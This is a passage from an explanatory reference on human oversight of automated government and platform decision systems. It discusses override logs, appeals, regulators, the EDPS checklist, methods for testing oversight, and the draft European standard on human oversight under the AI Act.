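The EDPS's 2025 paper points out that sampling finds harm after it has happened and does nothing for people whose cases are not in the sample. When an auditor finds a mistake, the agency should therefore search its other files for similar cases. The paper also recommends checking more decisions where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This makes sense for many errors, but a system's confidence can also be high when its designers built the harmful outcome into it, so part of the sample should remain random.

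If the agency records the relevant characteristics, an analyst can measure differences between groups by calculating selection rates from all the decisions rather than a sample.

### From repeated overrides to a changed rule

Reviewers' overrides also contain information about the system. Suppose a program stops 10,000 payments a year because claimants missed an appointment, and reviewers restore 240 of them because the claimant was in hospital. Each override corrects one payment, but together they suggest that the rule lacks an exception. An agency could act on them as follows:

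1. Reviewers record a reason for every override.
2. An analyst counts the reasons each month and investigates any that keep recurring.
3. The analyst looks for the same facts in cases that reviewers did not change.
4. The agency changes the rule, or asks the ministry or parliament to do so if the rule is in legislation.
5. It reopens earlier decisions that the new rule would have changed.
6. It checks whether overrides for that reason become rarer.

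The search through unchanged cases matters most to claimants. If it shows that 600 of the 10,000 had been in hospital, the reviewers caught only 40% of them, and the other 360 lost their benefit because they were ill. Changing the rule and reopening the decisions helps all 360, including those who never complained.

The EDPS considers a system's design deficient if the system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, and says nobody should put such a system into production until the risks have been dealt with. Green similarly argued that having a reviewer should not make a flawed system acceptable.

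The checklist does not define "frequent", and the Polish job centres showed that an override rate is a poor way to measure it. A better measure is the share of unacceptable decisions in a carefully rechecked sample, excluding cases that the program refers to an official by design. If a program grants simple claims and leaves difficult ones to officials, frequent human decisions are intended.

Override logs reveal a problem only after reviewers have noticed it several times, and they omit the outcomes that everyone accepted. Where reviewers have no power to override, as in Australian home care, the logs are useful only if the agency lets reviewers record disagreement.

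### Authority to stop the system

If a reviewer suspects a general defect, correcting her own cases does little, because the program makes thousands of other decisions. The EDPS recommends giving staff "stop-the-line" authority to pause or halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

Stopping the system limits the damage from a suspected defect, but it does not help find the defect or compensate people for earlier decisions. It can also do harm. Halting the whole South African grant system over doubts about the bank check might have caused about 8 million people to miss a payment. A benefits agency could instead stop only new refusals and keep existing payments going while it investigates. Some people would receive money they were not entitled to, but that is usually easier to put right than a month without food money.

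An analyst who reads all the reviewers' notes may be better placed to stop the system than any one reviewer. If 50 reviewers each see one strange refusal a week, each might think little of it, but the analyst would see all 50. The analyst, as well as the reviewers, therefore needs the authority to stop the system.

### Appeals as a source of detection

Appeals can reveal facts missing from the agency's records. The woman with the funeral money knows what the deposits were for, and the agency may first learn this from her appeal. If many people give the same explanation, the agency has evidence of a defect in the rule.

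To appeal, people have to know that they can challenge a decision, understand the reason for it, and have the time, evidence and confidence to contest it. Knowing that a program was involved also matters, because someone who believes that an official considered her circumstances may not realise that nobody did. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, of whom 700 know that a program made the decision, 350 also understand what went wrong, and 70 appeal. If two thirds of the appeals succeed, the agency corrects about 47 decisions, and the other 953 people remain wrongly refused.

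People who appeal are also not typical of everyone wrongly refused. An agency might wrongly refuse 500 people who speak the official language well and 500 who do not. If 10% of the fluent speakers and 2% of the others appealed, it would receive 50 appeals from the first group and 10 from the second. A manager who looked only at appeals would conclude that the problem mainly affected fluent speakers. For the same reason, retraining a model on complaints could improve it only for people who complain.

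By a rough estimate, only about 1% of people assessed for Australian home care asked for a review. About 800 did so in the first five months, when assessors would have completed more than 80,000 assessments if they kept up the previous year's pace of at least 200,000. More than half of the requests with published outcomes ended without a decision on the merits, but most of the others led to a change.

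In private Medicare plans in the United States, people appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals. These figures include decisions by staff as well as by software, and strong cases are probably overrepresented among the appeals. But when few refusals are appealed and most of those appeals succeed, there is reason to examine the refusals that nobody challenged.

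Unsuccessful appeals can be even better evidence of a defective rule than successful ones, because an official who applies the same rule to the appeal will reject it. An agency that studies only successful appeals will miss these cases. It could ask officials to mark every appeal they rejected because the rule required it, and treat a growing number of these rejections as it would treat repeated overrides.

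The EDPS also suggests feedback forms and anonymous reports, which take less effort than an appeal, and recommends telling people what changed as a result. Forms and reports can bring in more warnings, but a form that nobody has to answer does not replace a right to a decision.

### Regulators, ombudsmen, courts and workers' representatives

Outside bodies can act when the agency will not. They differ in what they can examine, how quickly they respond and whether their decisions are binding.

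A regulator can demand records that an individual would never see and can order changes or impose fines. But it enforces particular laws, so it may have no power to act on an unfair outcome that breaks none of them. Regulators also often depend on tips. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has set up one tool for complaints about breaches of the AI Act and another for whistleblowers. An employee who has read a system's specification may recognise an unlawful design long before an affected person does.

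An ombudsman can criticise administration that is lawful but unreasonable, so the role suits many cases where a system causes harm while working as designed. In April 2026 the Australian Ombudsman announced an investigation of the automated tool used in home care assessments. Just afterwards, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) cited public reports that reviewers could not override the tool. The Ombudsman published his findings six months later but could only recommend a change. Ombudsmen also rely on what agencies tell them, as the favourable 2017 report on Robodebt showed.

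Such bodies also need money, expertise and independence. About a fifth of the EU's national fundamental rights bodies, which include ombudsmen and equality bodies, reported problems such as threats to their independence or intimidation of their leaders, according to The Brussels Times' *Fundamental rights bodies face rising threats as EU calls for urgent reforms* (2026).

Courts can declare a rule invalid, and governments normally have to comply. But judges can decide only the cases people bring, and an appeal can keep the old rule in force for years, as happened in South Africa. Courts can also base a general rule on unrepresentative cases. The first Dutch parents to reach the highest court had documented almost none of their costs, which made the harsh approach look more reasonable than it later did.

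Workers' representatives can sometimes act before anyone is harmed, if the employer shows them criteria such as Deliveroo's definition of reliability. The EDPS recommends giving workers and affected communities "a seat at the table" during design. Representatives may still overlook people outside the workforce, such as rejected applicants, and benefit claimants often have no equivalent representatives.

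### How the cases came to light

The main cases in this reference took between one year and about nine to reach a turning point:

| Case | Who raised the problem | Turning point | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents who appealed | Court changed its approach, 2019 | About 8 years after the first disputes |
| Polish jobseeker profiles | A digital rights group | Constitutional Tribunal ruling, 2018 | 4 years |
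| Robodebt | Government lawyers, before the launch | Solicitor-General's advice, 2019 | 4 years |
| Barcelona job matching | An auditor | Published audit, 2026 | 4 to 9 years after the decisions |
| Uber suspensions | Drivers and a human rights organisation | Fine, 2026 | 4 to 8 years after the conduct |
| South African bank check | Two organisations that sued | High Court ruling, 2025, under appeal | Almost 3 years |
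| Australian home care | Assessors, clients and senators | Ombudsman's report, 2026 | 1 year |

No reviewer's override was the turning point in any of these cases. The home care assessors came closest, but they could not correct the tool's results and had to criticise it publicly instead. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reviewers, because defects they notice early and the agency quietly fixes rarely become public cases.

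### Institutionalised distrust in a benefits agency

The delays are partly a matter of organisation, since agencies tend to assume that their own staff and systems work well. Johann Laux, a researcher on AI governance, proposed the opposite assumption in 2023. He drew on the idea in democratic theory that people can reasonably trust a government if its institutions are designed for officials who may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. The EDPS's 2025 paper summarises his six principles of "institutionalised distrust", which a benefits agency might apply as follows:

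1. Justification: the agency publishes a report on why it needs the program and what it expects to achieve. For the appointment rule, it would have to explain why losing four weeks' benefit helps people find work.
2. Periodic mandates: auditors serve for a fixed term, so that they do not become too close to the agency or depend on it for further contracts.
3. Collective decisions: several people decide on severe penalties or supervise the program.
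4. Limited institutional competence: each body has a narrow task. The unit that runs the program does not decide appeals against it, and the auditors cannot rewrite the benefit rules.
5. Justiciability and accountability: claimants can go to court over a refusal.
6. Transparency: the agency discloses whether reviewers really make decisions, whether they use AI to do so, and how well they perform in tests.

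Justification could expose a bad rule before it takes effect, and transparency lets outsiders find one later. The other principles mostly make it harder for one person or office to ignore the problem.

They have costs. A new auditor may need months to learn benefit law, so frequent rotation can weaken the audits. Involving more people also has effects that depend on how the agency combines their judgements. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 200 of 10,000 decisions are unacceptable. Each reviewer would correct 40% of these and wrongly change 2% of the sound ones. If two reviewers check every decision and their mistakes are independent, the results are:

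| Who can change a decision | Corrected | Spoiled | Unacceptable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 196 | 316 |
| Either of two reviewers | 128 | 388 | 460 |
| Two reviewers who agree | 32 | 4 | 172 |

Requiring agreement is the only arrangement here that leaves fewer unacceptable decisions than no review, although it also corrects the fewest. In practice, the two reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, because both see the same file and have had the same training. In the Dutch childcare cases, a large number of judges made the same mistake. The EDPS cites research suggesting that institutionalised distrust may also fail where an organisation's unwritten norms are biased.

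### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS turned much of its earlier advice into the May 2026 checklist, which EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight. The checklist covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, but it is not a formal test of legal compliance.

One part applies to any system that may affect people. The institution should assign responsibilities, train staff on known failures and give them a plain-language reason for each decision. At least two people should independently check decisions with legal effects, and the institution should have a procedure for settling disagreements. When something goes wrong, it should look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. It should also test from time to time how well staff decide without the system, to see whether they have lost the ability to judge cases themselves.

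The other part concerns staff who can intervene. Their job descriptions should mention the power to override. These staff should have a maximum workload, no other tasks while reviewing, and time to recover after distressing cases. The institution should log and analyse every override, commission independent audits, and plant fictional anomalies to test whether staff are paying attention.

These measures address many of the reasons reviewers fail. The workload limit, for example, would have helped the Robodebt staff whose managers rewarded volume. But the checklist has no item on comparing results between groups or checking whether the rule the system applies is lawful. It also calls for institutions to reconsider their oversight when the system changes, but not when the law does, which was the problem with Australia's cancelled unemployment payments.

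The checklist suggests giving management figures such as the error detection rate and override frequency. Override frequency can mislead if it becomes a target, because reviewers can raise it by changing sound decisions.

### Testing whether oversight works

An institution could meet every requirement on a checklist while its reviewers caught no unlawful or unethical outcomes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests, from checklists to experiments.

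An auditor using a checklist for Article 14 of the AI Act might check whether reviewers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. These checks are quick and cheap, but being told about automation bias does not prevent it, and nobody can list every condition that matters, from a reviewer's skills to the length of her shift. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

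In an experiment, reviewers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the reviewers noticed problematic outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the decisions that should be overridden. Researchers could also compare different oversight arrangements.

A benefits agency could do this by extending the planted cases described earlier. Experienced lawyers would agree on the correct outcomes beforehand, and some of the planted decisions would be sound. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, might see a short statement from the claimant along with the bank data, while the rest saw only the bank data. If the first group caught many more mistakes, the agency would have good evidence for asking claimants to explain unusual deposits.

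The sound cases matter as much as the mistaken ones, because reviewers who reject everything would catch every mistake. The test also needs many of them. In the earlier example, reviewers who corrected half of the unacceptable decisions did more harm than good if they wrongly changed more than about 1% of the sound ones. If they wrongly changed 3 of 300 planted sound cases (1%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the agency still could not tell whether review was improving the results. It would need several thousand sound cases, perhaps spread over many reviewers and months, or a sample of real decisions that experts have rechecked.

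Langer and colleagues acknowledge that experiments require specialist staff and may have to be repeated after an update or a change of personnel. Results from one setting may not hold in another. Small organisations could find this too expensive, and uncertainty about what the law requires may discourage them from using AI at all. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive. Requiring at least a small experiment every time would be reasonable for decisions as serious as stopping a benefit, because checklists cannot measure whether reviewers catch problems.

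Planted cases cannot test reviewers on questions without an agreed answer, such as which of several conflicting definitions of fairness to use. They would only measure whether reviewers agree with whoever wrote the test. A court or legislature has to settle the question first.

### The European standard

A technical standard could specify how much testing providers have to do. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are writing one on human oversight for the AI Act at the Commission's request. DIN, the German standards body, published the English draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

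DIN's table of contents for the draft lists clauses on reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, monitoring continuously and testing for automation bias. It also lists clauses on the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing a system to a safe state. BSI's British consultation page, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An authority that buys a finished system may therefore get less guidance on staffing and workloads than the provider gets on design.

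If the enquiry is positive, the standard can be published without the usual formal vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted this shortcut as an exceptional measure to speed up the AI standards. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, so a weakness critics have already pointed out could remain in the first. A related standard on quality management is further along, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists its formal vote as closed in June 2026.

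Once the oversight standard is published, it will still need to go through the European Commission to gain legal effect. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews whether a standard matches the AI Act, then submits a reference to it for the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the corresponding requirements unless they prove otherwise. For human oversight, this presumption would cover the provider's duties under Article 14. A claimant could still argue that a refusal broke social security or discrimination law.
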